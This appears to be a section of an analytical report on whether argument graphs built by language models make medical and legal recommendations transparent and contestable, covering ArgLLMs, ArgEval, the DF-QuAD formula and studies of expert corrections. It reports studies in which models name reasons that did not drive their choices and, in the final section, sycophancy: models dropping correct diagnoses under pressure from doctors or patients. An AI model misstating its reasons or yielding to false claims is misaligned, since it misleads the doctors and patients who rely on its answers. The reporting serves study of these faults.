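*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), by two of the researchers behind ArgLLMs, tested whether the attribute a model names as most important to a choice is the one that drove it. This matters a good deal for argument graphs, which present a model's stated reasons. The researchers gave eight model configurations a large number of invented choices. In one set, the model chose between two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and named the attribute that had mattered most. The researchers used each model's earlier choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. These estimates predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute the model named matched the estimated main driver only 61.0% of the time.

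In some of these mismatches, two attributes had nearly equal influence. Disagreement fell to 11% in the quarter of cases with the clearest main driver. Other mismatches were real. When the researchers hid one attribute at a time in 314 of them, hiding the attribute the estimates had identified changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named.

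Freedman and Toni then tried ArgLLM-style scoring. In a fresh conversation, they asked the same model to rate from 0 to 1 how decisive each attribute was. The ratings varied less from run to run than the direct answers did, but the highest-rated attribute matched the estimated driver 61.3% of the time, practically the same as before.

The choices were artificial, and real cases may differ, but the result suggests that an argument graph is a poor guide to how the model itself would decide. ArgLLMs replaces the model's own way of deciding with a formula, and its graph is faithful to that formula. A doctor who sees a score of 0.9 learns how much the argument counted in the calculation, but not how much it would have swayed the model if the model had decided on its own.

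### What happens before the formula

The guarantee of faithfulness therefore applies only once the formula runs. Before that, a language model chooses which arguments to write and how highly to score them, and nobody can inspect how it chooses. A wrong diagnosis in the patient's notes could lead the model to write a persuasive argument for the wrong drug. If the model leaves an argument out, the graph doesn't show that anything is missing.

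GPT-4o's results on medical claims in the previous section give a rough idea of how much can be lost when the arguments alone decide the verdict. Its accuracy was 80% to 83% when it also scored the claim itself, but only 74% to 76% when it didn't. Evidently, something that helped GPT-4o answer correctly didn't reach the verdict through the arguments. The model may have omitted decisive arguments or scored them badly, or the formula may have combined them badly, but the accuracy figures don't show which.

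The glioblastoma experiments by Dejl and colleagues are evidence against always having the model score the option itself. They include 12 pairs of versions that differ only in whether the model scored the treatment, and scoring it lowered the label match rate in all 12. In ArgEval, where the model scored each treatment before seeing any patient, the rate fell by about 0.01 to 0.32. In the adapted version of ArgLLMs, where the model had the patient's description, the rate fell by only about 0.02, and the ranking of treatments improved in three of the four pairs.

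Timing probably explains most of the difference between these results and GPT-4o's, but the model matters too. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, scoring the medical claim itself raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by seven or eight percentage points. For two smaller models, the effect ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of three. The option's own score can therefore change the result substantially in either direction.

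### Where the base scores come from

The scores on the individual arguments are no easier to verify. It is unclear why 0.8 rather than 0.6 would be the right score for "X relieved symptoms in trials". Freedman and colleagues accept that such scores are subjective and that people would probably disagree widely about them, so they judged the scores indirectly, by whether the final verdicts were correct.

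*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* used the same measure to compare four ways of setting base scores. One was to ask the model for a number. The other three had the model produce ten versions of its text and estimated its confidence from how much they differed. Asking for a number gave the best accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model, data set and graph design, and it was never significantly worse than the best method.

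That is a good reason to choose asking over the three alternatives, which also cost more to run, but it does little to show that the scores can be trusted. The models were small, and each combination ran only once. On medical claims decided by the arguments alone, asking produced accuracies of 57% to 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

When both options in a choice had the same rating for an attribute, that attribute could not help decide between them. Freedman and Toni found that three of the eight model configurations still gave such attributes a positive score about 88% of the time, averaging roughly 0.3. The models were apparently scoring partly how important the attribute is in general. In a medical graph, a model could similarly give "X can damage the kidneys" a high score because kidney damage is serious, whether or not this patient is at risk.

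### Settings that the graph does not show

ArgEval's results also depended heavily on its setup. With gpt-oss-20b, label match rates ranged from 0.44 to 0.85 across eight versions that differed in only three settings: whether the graph had one or two layers of arguments, whether the model scored the treatment itself, and whether the model followed a template of questions about the treatment that the researchers had developed with an expert.

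The results don't provide a rule for choosing the settings. With a neutral starting score and one layer of arguments, adding the template raised gpt-oss-20b's match rate from 0.69 to 0.80. With two layers, it lowered the rate from 0.85 to 0.70. For the other model, Qwen3-30B, the template lowered the rate slightly with one layer and raised it from 0.79 to 0.88 with two. Dejl and colleagues suggest that ArgEval is so sensitive to these settings because any flaw in a general graph carries over to every patient.

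Each of these versions produces a readable graph that determines its recommendations. A doctor cannot tell from the graph whether it came from the version that scored 0.85 or the one that scored 0.44. Someone has to test the system on cases with known answers before she uses it, just as they would for a system that displayed no arguments.

### Checking the most influential arguments

Defenders of argument graphs can reply that a reviewer doesn't need to know where everything in the graph came from. Freedman and colleagues point out that software can calculate how much each argument contributes to the result, so users need to check only the most significant arguments and their scores. The reviewer can also check those arguments' sources, if they have any.

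This is a sensible way to catch a false argument. If the recommendation depends mainly on an invented trial showing that X works, the doctor will look for that trial first and discover that it doesn't exist. The systems only partly support such checks at present. ArgEval records which guideline passages mention each treatment, but the graphs Dejl and colleagues define do not link each argument to a particular passage.

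An omitted contraindication is a harder test. Suppose "give X" starts with a strength of 0.5. The argument that X treats the patient's condition effectively supports it with a strength of 0.9, and the argument that X often causes nausea attacks it with a strength of 0.4. The support is stronger by 0.5, so the final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the system recommends X.

A simple way to measure an argument's influence is to remove it and see how much the result changes. Removing the argument about effectiveness lowers the result by 0.45, and removing the one about nausea raises it by 0.20. The doctor checks both against good sources and finds them true, but the patient would still receive the wrong drug because the model left out the contraindication. The software can rank only the arguments it has, so the contraindication is not on her list. If the model had included it as an attack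 with a strength of 0.95, the pooled attack would have been 0.97 and the final strength 0.465, too low for a recommendation.

This weakness matters because most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' tests were omissions. The models omitted actions rather than arguments, but a graph about whether to give X would also fail to show that a needed test was missing.

An argument graph gives an expert little warning that an objection is missing. ArgLLMs lets the model decline to write an argument, so when the graph shows nothing against a recommendation, there may be no good objection, or the model may have failed to produce one. A fixed list of questions might help by prompting the model to look for objections. For example, the first question in ArgEval's template is whether the patient is free of contraindications to the treatment.

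ArgEval made this sort of mistake while using that template. For a patient with a tumour in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, it ranked surgery, which was unsuitable, above a chemotherapy drug that was a possible treatment. The general graph contained the relevant objections to surgery, but the model that filled in the patient's form failed to infer that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus, so the software deleted them. A doctor looking at the patient's graph would have seen the case for surgery without the objections that should have ruled it out.

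Dejl and colleagues traced the error to the form, which nobody could have done with an ordinary chatbot's answer. But they already knew from the labels that surgery was wrong for this patient. A doctor would have to suspect the omission from her own knowledge, then look beyond the patient's graph to find the cause. It would help to show deleted arguments in grey, each with the condition that the patient supposedly failed to meet. She could then see that the system had generated an objection to surgery and removed it for a bad reason. This would not help if the model had never written the objection.

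## What contesting a recommendation guarantees

Claim 3 is that a correction moves the recommendation as the reviewer intended. Freedman and colleagues proved part of this for ArgLLMs. They showed which way a correction can move the result, but not how far. A doctor who has spotted a contraindication needs the result to move far enough to change the recommendation.

### Contesting, overriding and asking again

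A doctor who disagrees with a recommendation to give drug X can override it by not giving the drug. This always works because the decision is hers. But overriding doesn't change the software's reasoning, and unless she records her reason, nobody can trace that reason later.

She could also type her objection into a chatbot and ask again (re-prompting), but she would have no assurance that the new answer gave the objection the right weight.

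Users contest a recommendation by changing a score, an argument or a link in the graph. The formula then recalculates the result from the edited graph, and the edit stays on record. Dejl and colleagues' ArgLLM-App also lets users type information into a chat box, and the app can turn it into arguments and attach them where they seem relevant. This is convenient, but a language model determines where the user's objection goes, so any guarantee covers only what happens after that step.

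Contestation is local if it affects only the current case and global if it also affects later cases. Edits in ArgLLMs are always local, because the next case gets a new graph. In ArgEval, a doctor can make a local edit by correcting the form that describes one patient, or a global edit by changing the general graph that the software reuses for everyone.

### The two proved properties

In the proof, an argument is favourable if the route from it to the root contains an even number of attacks (including zero), and unfavourable if the number is odd. An objection to an objection is therefore favourable.

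Let Q be the graph before an edit and Q′ the graph after it. Let α* be the root, β the argument that the reviewer edits or adds, τ the base score and σ the final strength. Both properties have the same conclusion:

- If β is favourable, σ(α*) in Q′ ≥ σ(α*) in Q.
- If β is unfavourable, σ(α*) in Q′ ≤ σ(α*) in Q.

The first property, base score contestability, applies when the only change is a higher score for an argument β, so that τ′(β) > τ(β). The second, argument relation contestability, applies when the only change is a new argument β with a single link to an existing argument. Raising the score of a favourable argument, or adding one, never lowers the conclusion's strength, and doing the same with an unfavourable argument never raises it. Lowering a score or deleting an added argument reverses these effects.

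The proof traces the edit's effect along the path to the root. Strengthening an argument can't weaken an argument it supports or strengthen one it attacks. Each attack on the path reverses the direction of the effect, so an even number of attacks leaves the direction unchanged. Adding an argument has the same effect as raising its score from 0, because an argument with a strength of 0 contributes nothing to the pooled strength.

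"Never lowers" allows the result to stay the same. If one supporter already has a strength of 1, pooled support is 1 and another supporter adds nothing. Similarly, a root with a base score of 1 stays at 1 until pooled attack exceeds pooled support, so a doctor could add a sound objection without changing the result. Freedman and colleagues also define stricter versions of the two properties, which require the result to change. The quadratic energy model satisfies them except when scores are at the very ends of the scale, but DF-QuAD does not.

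The guarantee also depends on the graph being a tree. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, point out that an argument with several routes to the conclusion can both support and undermine it. For example, "the patient is young" could support both "she will tolerate a full dose" and "she will live long enough to suffer late side effects". Raising its score might strengthen or weaken the case for a full dose, depending on the other numbers. In graphs with loops, which ArgRAG allows, the strengths may never settle on a value.

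### Editing the drug example

In the earlier example, "give drug X" has a base score of 0.5, one supporter with a strength of 0.8 and one attacker with a strength of 0.6. Its final strength is 0.6, and the system recommends anything above 0.5. Several possible edits, each made to this original graph, have the following effects:

| Edit | Final strength | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | Yes |
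| Add an objection of 0.7 to giving the drug | 0.46 | No |
| Add the same objection to the supporting argument | 0.32 | No |
| Add an objection of 0.4 to giving the drug | 0.52 | Yes |
| Add the same weaker objection to the supporting argument | 0.44 | No |
| Add a mistaken supporter of 0.7 | 0.67 | Yes |

If the doctor's objection adds a second attacking argument of strength 0.7, the pooled attack rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.88. This exceeds the support by 0.08, so the final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.46, and the system stops recommending the drug. If the doctor directs the same objection at the supporting argument instead, the support falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.24. The original attack of 0.6 then exceeds the support by 0.36, and the final strength is 0.32.

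Placement matters even more for the weaker objection. An objection of 0.4 leaves the recommendation standing if she attaches it to the drug but reverses it if she attaches it to the supporting argument. Both edits satisfy the proved properties because both lower the score.

It isn't always obvious where an objection belongs. In the example from Vasileiou and colleagues, the doctor attaches the contraindication to the argument that X treats the condition effectively. Another doctor might reasonably attach it to the root, because a contraindication is a reason not to give the drug and doesn't make it less effective. Lawyers face the same choice, since "a higher court overruled this precedent" is an objection to one argument, while "the claim is out of time" applies to the whole case.

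A reviewer also cannot rely on always objecting to a supporting argument. If the drug had two supporting arguments of strength 0.8, an objection of strength 0.7 to one of them would leave the final strength at 0.62, while the same objection to the drug itself would lower it to 0.54. Neither objection would reverse the recommendation.

The formula responds just as reliably to mistaken edits. If the doctor adds an argument from a withdrawn guideline and scores it 0.7, pooled support rises to 0.94 and the final strength to 0.67. The proposal therefore also needs claim 4, that experts' corrections are good.

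In an example from Freedman and colleagues, ArgLLMs wrongly labelled a claim false because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. A user who noticed the bad reasoning in that argument could lower its score to 0.5, which changed the label to true. In a second example, adding a supporting argument had the same effect. But in both illustrations the right answer was already known. The paper's experiments measured accuracy before any correction, so they don't show how often an edit succeeds where re-prompting would fail.

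### How far objections can push the result

Further worked examples, which are illustrations rather than published results, show the limits of DF-QuAD. Pooled attack can't exceed 1. If it reaches 1, the formula gives b − b × (1 − S), or b × S, where b is the root's base score and S is its pooled support. Objections attached directly to the root therefore can't push its final strength below b × S.

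ArgLLMs allows a supporter to have a strength of 1, since the model can give any score up to 100%. If a drug has such a supporter and a base score of 0.5, no number of attackers can bring its final score below 0.5. For example, three attackers of strength 0.9 have a combined strength of 0.999 and bring the score down to 0.5005, so the system still recommends the drug.

A high starting score causes the same problem even when the support is weaker. If the root in the original drug example started at 0.9 instead of 0.5, its score could not fall below 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The doctor could add an absolute contraindication with the maximum score of 1, and the system would still recommend the drug at 0.72. This is worrying because the version of ArgLLMs that did best on GPT-4o's medical claims starts from the model's own confidence, which may well be that high.

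She could get around the limit by lowering the root's base score or by attacking the supporting argument. An objection of 0.7 would cut a supporter from 1 to 0.3. But she would have to know she needed to do this, and the supporting argument might be true. A system for prescribing probably needs a separate rule that excludes a drug if the patient has an absolute contraindication to it, whatever the rest of the graph contains.

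Researchers know about this behaviour. Potyka and Booth, in *Balancing Open-Mindedness and Conservativeness in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, call a formula open-minded if enough contrary arguments can overturn a prior belief. Spieler, Potyka and Staab (2021) write in *Learning Gradual Argumentation Frameworks using Genetic Algorithms* that DF-QuAD can violate this property, while the quadratic energy model satisfies it. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) adds that under DF-QuAD a single attacker or supporter with a score near 1 almost completely determines its target's strength, whatever the target's base score.

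That last finding concerns an attacker or supporter on its own. A lone attacker with strength 1 reduces its target to 0 under DF-QuAD, but only to half the target's base score under quadratic energy. In the example with the absolute contraindication, which also has a supporter, switching to quadratic energy would lower the result from 0.72 to about 0.55, but the system would still recommend the drug. The doctor would need further objections to reverse the recommendation and may not have any.

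The opposite problem is that a reviewer can reverse a recommendation by repeating a weak objection. Suppose the drug has a base score of 0.5 and one supporter of 0.75. With a single objection of 0.4, its final score is 0.675. If the reviewer enters the objection three times in different words, the pooled attack is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.784, and the final score falls to 0.483, which reverses the recommendation even though she has added no information.

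Quadratic energy doesn't solve this either. It adds the three scores and gives about 0.42. Its open-mindedness makes repetition more powerful, because enough paraphrases can push the result almost to 0. Freedman and colleagues suggest using the originality of new arguments to decide how many a model generates, but that wouldn't stop a reviewer from repeating herself. Software could warn her when a new argument closely resembles an existing one, though it would sometimes mistake two independent trials with similar findings for the same trial.

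### Working backwards from a desired result

A reviewer could name the result she wants and have software find the edits, instead of trying one edit after another. Yin and colleagues developed a method that does this by changing the weights of links in the graph. Each weight is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the strength passing along the link, and changing it expresses a different view of the link's relevance. An earlier method by three of the same researchers searches for changes to arguments' base scores, which express how much one believes each argument.

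The software raises each weight by a tiny amount, recalculates the conclusion's strength and records how much it moved. It then adjusts all the weights in proportion to their effects and repeats the process until the strength is within 0.01 of the target. Yin and colleagues proved that, in graphs without loops, adjusting the weights can give the conclusion any strength between a calculable minimum and maximum. That range always includes the conclusion's base score, because giving every link to it a weight of 0 removes all the arguments from the calculation.

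The researchers tested the method with DF-QuAD and two other formulas on random graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, with 100 graphs of each size. It reached the target every time, in under 1.5 seconds on average. The target was always the midpoint of the possible range, so a solution was certain to exist. Because the graphs' numbers and links were random, the test could not show whether the changes made sense as reasoning. They left studies with users to future work.

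In the drug example, the result would fall from 0.6 to 0.5 if the supporting link had a weight of 0.75, or if the supporter's base score were 0.6 instead of 0.8. This could help a doctor correct the reasoning, because she would learn that the recommendation depends on rating the evidence for the drug above 0.6 and could then read the trials to judge whether they justify that rating.

But the doctor could also accept the software's 0.6 because it gives her the answer she already wanted. The graph would then be a justification written after the decision, which is the fault Freedman and colleagues find in chatbots' explanations. An auditor could not distinguish the two cases from the final scores alone. The record would also have to show that the software proposed the number and what evidence the doctor checked before accepting it.

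Yin and colleagues' main example is a film recommender. When a user disagrees with a film's score of 0.827 and prefers 0.3, the software changes the weights to match. This is reasonable for films because users are the authority on their own taste. How much a patient minds nausea is also a matter of taste, but whether a drug will damage her kidneys is a question of fact. The method seems better suited to questions of taste.

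Related research could help auditors more directly by identifying which edits changed a result. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) describes a 2024 method that compares a graph before and after several edits that changed how its arguments rank by strength. The method searches for sets of edits that could have caused the change on their own, then narrows these to sets whose reversal would restore the original ranking. If a doctor made ten edits and two of them reversed the recommendation, a supervisor could start with those two.

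### ArgEval's correction experiment

The best evidence that a correction can help later patients comes from ArgEval. Dejl and colleagues call a method globally contestable if correcting it on one case can improve its performance on other cases of the same kind. To demonstrate this, they deliberately chose a moderately accurate version, which used gpt-oss-20b and had a label match rate of 0.8009.

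The researchers corrected the system's recommendations for the patient described earlier, an older person with a tumour in the thalamus. The system rightly recommended a shorter course of radiotherapy, but it ranked two unsuitable treatments, surgery and a longer course of radiotherapy, above the chemotherapy drug. The graph for the longer course included two correct attacking arguments that older patients usually do better with the shorter one. Four supporting arguments, based on the patient's good general condition, outweighed them. The researchers slightly raised the scores of the attacking arguments and lowered those of the supporting arguments until the longer course's final strength was just below 0.5.

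The error about surgery came from the patient's form, so the researchers rewrote the descriptions of two entries on it.

After these two corrections, the match rate over all 360 invented patients rose from 0.8009 to 0.8784, or about 251 more matching recommendations out of 3,240. The ranking score rose from 0.965 to 0.978. Both results were higher than those of any other method the researchers had tried with the same model.

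The two corrections produced an impressive improvement, but the starting score was low. The same model scored 0.8775 when asked directly, so the corrected system led by only about three recommendations. The experiment shows that someone can repair a mediocre version of ArgEval, but not that the repaired version would give a hospital better recommendations than the model alone.

In the test, any correction concerning older patients or the thalamus was also bound to affect many patients, because 120 of the 360 had a tumour in the thalamus and 180 were aged 75 or 85. Real patients vary more, and a correction prompted by one of them might apply to few others or interact badly with conditions that the test left out.

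The researchers also made the edits themselves, on a patient from the test set, and they had labels showing which treatments were wrong. A doctor using the system would have to notice the error without labels. A stronger test would have doctors correct one group of cases, then measure the effect on cases nobody had looked at while making the edits.

The proved properties cover only the first correction. Every score change in the graph for the longer course counted against the treatment, so DF-QuAD guaranteed that the treatment's strength would not rise for any patient. The second correction changed the instructions that a language model reads when it fills in the form. This re-prompting worked here, but no theorem guarantees that the model will interpret the new wording correctly for the next patient.

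A bad global edit spreads as far as a good one. If a doctor wrongly lowers the score of an objection, the treatment's strength will rise or stay the same for every later patient to whom that objection applies. Even a good edit can make recommendations worse for other patients. Lowering the scores of arguments for the longer course may be right for an 85-year-old, but some of those arguments may also apply to a 50-year-old who should have that treatment. The overall match rate rose in this test, so the gains outweighed any such losses, but recommendations may still have got worse for some groups of patients.

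### Who should approve global edits

ArgEval lets users change the general graphs, but its design includes no approval step. Letting every doctor make such changes alone would be unwise. A doctor is responsible for the patient in front of her and has good reason to act quickly, but she may know little about the other patients the change would affect. Two doctors who disagreed could also keep reversing each other's changes.

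It would be sensible to let the treating doctor make local edits immediately and submit global ones as proposals. For the patient with the thalamus tumour, the doctor could correct the form, which would restore the objections to surgery in that patient's graph. A specialist who knows the guidelines could then decide whether to change the form's wording for everyone. Hospitals already have committees that approve changes to drug lists and treatment protocols, and a general argument graph has a similar role.

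Before approving an edit, the committee should see its source and test it on cases with known answers, including cases of patients unlike the one who prompted it. It should look at results for each group of patients as well as the average. It should also keep the previous version of the graph, so that it can undo a bad edit and find the patients whose recommendations changed while it was in use. This work takes specialists' time and delays good corrections, which reduces the appeal of fixing an error once for everyone.

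In court, judges' edits should stay local unless there is a public procedure for changing the graph they share. A committee of specialists would not be enough, because a correction to the shared graph in one case would affect later litigants who had no chance to argue against it, even if they could contest the recommendations in their own cases.

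## What experts add when they supply their own arguments

Claim 4 is that experts' corrections make the recommendation more accurate. DF-QuAD responds to bad corrections as readily as to good ones, so the claim depends on what doctors and lawyers know that the language model doesn't, and on how often they are right when they disagree with it.

### Facts, professional knowledge and weight

A reviewer can add a fact about the case, general professional knowledge, or a judgment about how much a reason should count.

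| What the expert adds | Medical example | Legal example |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the case | The patient stopped taking her blood thinner a month ago | The client has a letter in which the other side agreed to extend the deadline |
| General professional knowledge | Older patients with this tumour usually do better with a shorter course of radiotherapy | A higher court has overruled the precedent |
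| A judgment of weight | Results in mice should count for little when choosing a treatment for a person | One supreme court ruling should outweigh several from lower courts |

Experts have the clearest advantage when they know facts about the case that the model wasn't given. Even a very capable model can't use a letter that is missing from its input. An auditor can also check such facts later by reading the letter or asking the patient.

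Experts have a smaller advantage in general knowledge, because the model may have learned the same guidelines and may reproduce them more reliably than a tired doctor. ArgEval, for example, had already generated the argument about older patients and radiotherapy, but gave it too little weight.

The weights experts assign are their hardest contribution to check, but may also be the one they are best placed to make. Vasileiou and colleagues expect the human partner to be strong at judging values and sensitive to context, while the software gathers and organises the evidence.

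A single objection often combines three claims. When a doctor adds a contraindication, she asserts that the patient has a certain condition, that the drug is dangerous for people with that condition, and that the danger outweighs the benefit. If she is right about the patient but wrong about the drug, software that recorded the three claims separately would make her mistake easier to find.

### An expert's questions in ArgEval

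The template that Dejl and colleagues wrote with an expert starts from a general rule, that doctors should recommend a treatment if it does the patient more good than harm and is at least as good as the alternatives it would rule out. Three questions then prompt the language model to look for arguments:

1. Is the patient free of contraindications?
2. Do the guidelines show a net benefit for this patient?
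3. Is there no better treatment that would rule this one out?

The expert contributed the questions, and the model had to answer them from the guidelines. Nothing in the template is specific to brain tumours.

The earlier comparison of settings showed that when the treatment started at 0.5, the template raised gpt-oss-20b's match rate in graphs with one layer of arguments but lowered it in graphs with two. The ranking of treatments also improved with one layer, from 0.933 to 0.965, and worsened with two, from 0.942 to 0.851.

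The full results are somewhat more favourable. Eight pairs of ArgEval versions differ only in whether they used the template. The template raised the match rate in six pairs, and the average gain across all eight was about 0.08. It lowered the match rate in the two versions that had scored highest without it. In the adapted version of ArgLLMs, the template raised the match rate in all four pairs, but never by more than 0.025.

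The expert's questions seem to have helped poor graphs more than good ones. This could be partly chance, because the paper gives only one result per version and an unusually high score is likely to fall on another attempt. Still, any oncologist would consider the questions sensible, and a hospital could not have told from reading them that they would lower one version's match rate by 0.15. An expert's contribution needs testing on known cases, as the model's arguments do.

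### What four professionals said about building the argument

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that breaks a set of documents into claims, evidence, the assumptions that connect them, and objections. Users assemble these pieces into an argument and can add their own. A language model may suggest additions, but they enter the argument only if the user accepts them. A language model also judges whether each piece supports or attacks a claim, and the user can overrule it. The software has no formula like DF-QuAD.

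In one of the researchers' demonstrations, an imaginary scientist examines whether a redesigned cancer immunotherapy helps patients. The software finds sixteen pieces of evidence for the claim and four against, but twelve of the sixteen come from four studies in mice, and the one trial in patients found no added benefit. The scientist marks the mouse results as doubtful evidence for human patients and narrows the claim to mice.

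Her judgment of how to weigh the evidence would matter even more in a system that used DF-QuAD. Twelve mouse findings with a strength of 0.3 each would combine to a strength of 0.99 and outweigh a patient trial with a strength of 0.9. But the researchers devised this example, so it illustrates what an expert could contribute and isn't evidence that experts usually would.

Vink and colleagues also interviewed four professionals: a data analyst at a consultancy, a business executive, a practising attorney and an immunology researcher. Each session lasted about an hour and included a guided demonstration. Two of the professionals made judgments about sources that a link labelled only "supports" does not record. The attorney described weighing cases by how recent they were and which court had decided them, and the immunologist gave little weight to papers that had not yet passed peer review.

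The participants had mixed feelings about letting software build the structure. The analyst described working through the documents as "my way of learning to understand" them and felt that handing over that process meant losing some control. The attorney valued the freedom to "play around with things" and did not want a rigid procedure. The immunologist was more positive, recognising every part of the structure from scientific papers and expecting it to give the model a useful framework too.

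The study recorded four people's reactions to a demonstration and did not measure accuracy, so it can't show whether decisions improve. But the analyst's comment points to a difficulty for ArgLLMs, which gives the doctor a finished graph. A doctor who normally comes to understand a case by working out the arguments may have less to add when the software has already worked them out.

### Does it help if the doctor goes first?

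In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors do better when they form their own opinion before seeing a language model's. The trial included 70 American doctors, almost all in internal medicine and 39 still in specialist training. Each had an hour to complete up to six written cases based on real patients. The model was a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate.

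In one group, 43 doctors first wrote their own assessments using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then gave these to the model, read its response and revised or kept their answers. In the other group, 27 doctors could use the model from the start. The model could then combine the doctor's assessment with its own in a table showing who had proposed each diagnosis and the evidence for and against it.

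The table resembles an argument graph with contributions from both sides, but a language model wrote it, and no formula calculated a result. The model also left out the joint analysis, which the design required, in 10% of the cases where the doctor had gone first.

Two physicians graded each answer without knowing whether it came from a doctor or the model. They gave credit for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

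| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors using ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors who went first, after seeing the model's assessment | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the model's assessment first | 85% |
| The model alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who later consulted the model, so there was no separate group without access to it. The figure for the model alone, 90% in the paper's abstract, comes from 30 of its answers.

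The order made no statistically significant difference to the overall score. The model-first group scored 3 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

Doctors who saw the model's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most directly. This was one of several secondary comparisons, so the result deserves some caution, but it does not support the idea that doctors make better decisions if they think through the case themselves first.

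The model clearly helped the doctors. Among doctors who went first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the doctors saw the model's assessment. There is much less evidence that doctors improved the model's answers. Neither group outscored the model alone, although the differences were small enough to be chance. GPT-4 is also an old model by now, and doctors would probably have less room to improve a current model's answers to such cases.

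One exchange does show an expert making a useful correction. The model claimed that a patient had a fever, but withdrew the claim after a doctor pointed out that the case description did not say so. The patient's temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual fever threshold of 100.4°F (38°C). In an argument graph, the doctor could have deleted any argument that relied on the fever and seen immediately whether the diagnosis changed.

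### Lung-cancer plans from 250 physicians

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, tested a system on patients who had several reasonable treatment options. For each patient, the system lists the main options, the conditions doctors must confirm before starting each one, and what to do if a condition is not met. For example, it might propose local radiotherapy if tests confirm that the cancer has returned and that the patient's lungs can tolerate treatment, with palliative care as the fallback. A doctor can inspect and revise these conditions much as she could the arguments in a graph, although the plans have no base scores or final strengths.

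Without seeing the system's plans, twenty senior specialists from six disciplines wrote six requirements for a good plan in each of 40 real cases. Then 250 physicians from 98 institutions each wrote their own plans for nine cases, three with only a summary, three with reference material from the system's knowledge base, and three with the system's full plan. Three AI models scored the 2,250 plans from 0 to 100 by how fully they met the specialists' requirements.

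The physicians averaged 53.4 without help, 61.1 with the reference material and 66.3 with the system's plan. The plan's 5-point advantage over the reference material suggests that organising information into options and conditions was useful in itself, although the two also differed in other ways.

When the system wrote its own answers in the physicians' format, they were shorter and scored 19.1 points higher on average than those of physicians who had seen its plan for the same case. On this measure, physicians lost much of what the system could provide and did not add enough to make up for it.

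That doesn't necessarily mean they made worse decisions. A physician who left out an option because it was wrong for the patient could lose points for it. The study didn't record which suggestions physicians adopted, changed or rejected, so nobody can tell how often this happened.

The score is also a rough measure of quality. It correlated fairly well (0.67) with two surgeons' opinions of whether plans were acceptable. But when the researchers deliberately removed relevant content from plans, the score fell in only 20 of 36 tests and rose in 15. All the cases had been used in some way to develop or evaluate the system, which may also have favoured the system.

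The argument-graph proposal would collect this kind of professional knowledge from experts. The study used the specialists' requirements only to grade the answers, and neither the system nor the physicians saw them. It therefore does not show how much the plans would have improved if the specialists had added their requirements directly.

Both studies also removed the experts' clearest advantage. The doctors and the models worked from the same written summaries, so no doctor could add anything she had learned by examining or questioning the patient. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that gathering this information is a core part of diagnosis and that their trial did not assess it. The results give reason to doubt that doctors can improve a model's answer just by drawing on general knowledge or weighing the same evidence better. They offer little evidence about doctors who know something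 the model doesn't, such as that a patient has stopped taking a blood thinner.

Some evidence from outside medicine and law suggests that a structured exchange can help. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) presents an assistant that identifies where its view differs from the user's, discusses the difference and can change its suggestion. Its exploratory study of graduate admissions suggested that this could make decisions more accurate and help people rely on the assistant more appropriately. But admissions decisions are quite different from prescribing, and an assistant that changes its advice in response to the user is useful only if the user's reasons are good.

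### When the expert is wrong

The main objection to expert-supplied arguments is that the model may change its answer to match a confident but mistaken expert, which researchers call sycophancy. This would make review harmful in some cases, because the expert's error would replace a correct recommendation and the model's agreement would make the error look confirmed.

*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) measured how often models abandoned correct medical answers for a user's false claim. They did so nearly three times as often when the user challenged an answer they had already given as when the false claim came with the original question. They also yielded more often to users presented as physicians or medical students. Both conditions are present when a doctor reads a model's recommendation and then objects to it, which is troubling for expert review.

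Fabricated evidence made models more likely to accept the claim it supported when it came with the question, but less likely when it came after they had answered, apparently because they then examined it more closely. Asking experts to support their objections with evidence might therefore help, but only if the model examines genuine and false evidence equally well.

Models also yield to people without medical authority. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), nine models made a diagnosis and then faced three rounds of pressure from a patient who believed a different one. They switched to the patient's wrong diagnosis 23.2% of the time overall, and 32.1% of the time when that diagnosis was close to the right one. The higher figure is probably more relevant to doctors, whose mistakes are usually plausible. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) cites other studies in which many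 models gave in at the first objections in a medical conversation.

These measurements all come from medicine. A model might defer to a confident lawyer in the same way, but the medical results can't show how often.

An expert can influence a model even without arguing with it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's assessment. The researchers checked 58 of its analyses. When the doctor had assessed the case first, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When the model had not seen a doctor's assessment, its list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time.

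The sample covered only two of the six cases, and agreeing with a doctor is not an error if she is right. But a second opinion is less useful if the first has influenced it. A doctor who saw her own three diagnoses on the model's list might reasonably take this as independent confirmation, even though her diagnoses had partly shaped the list.

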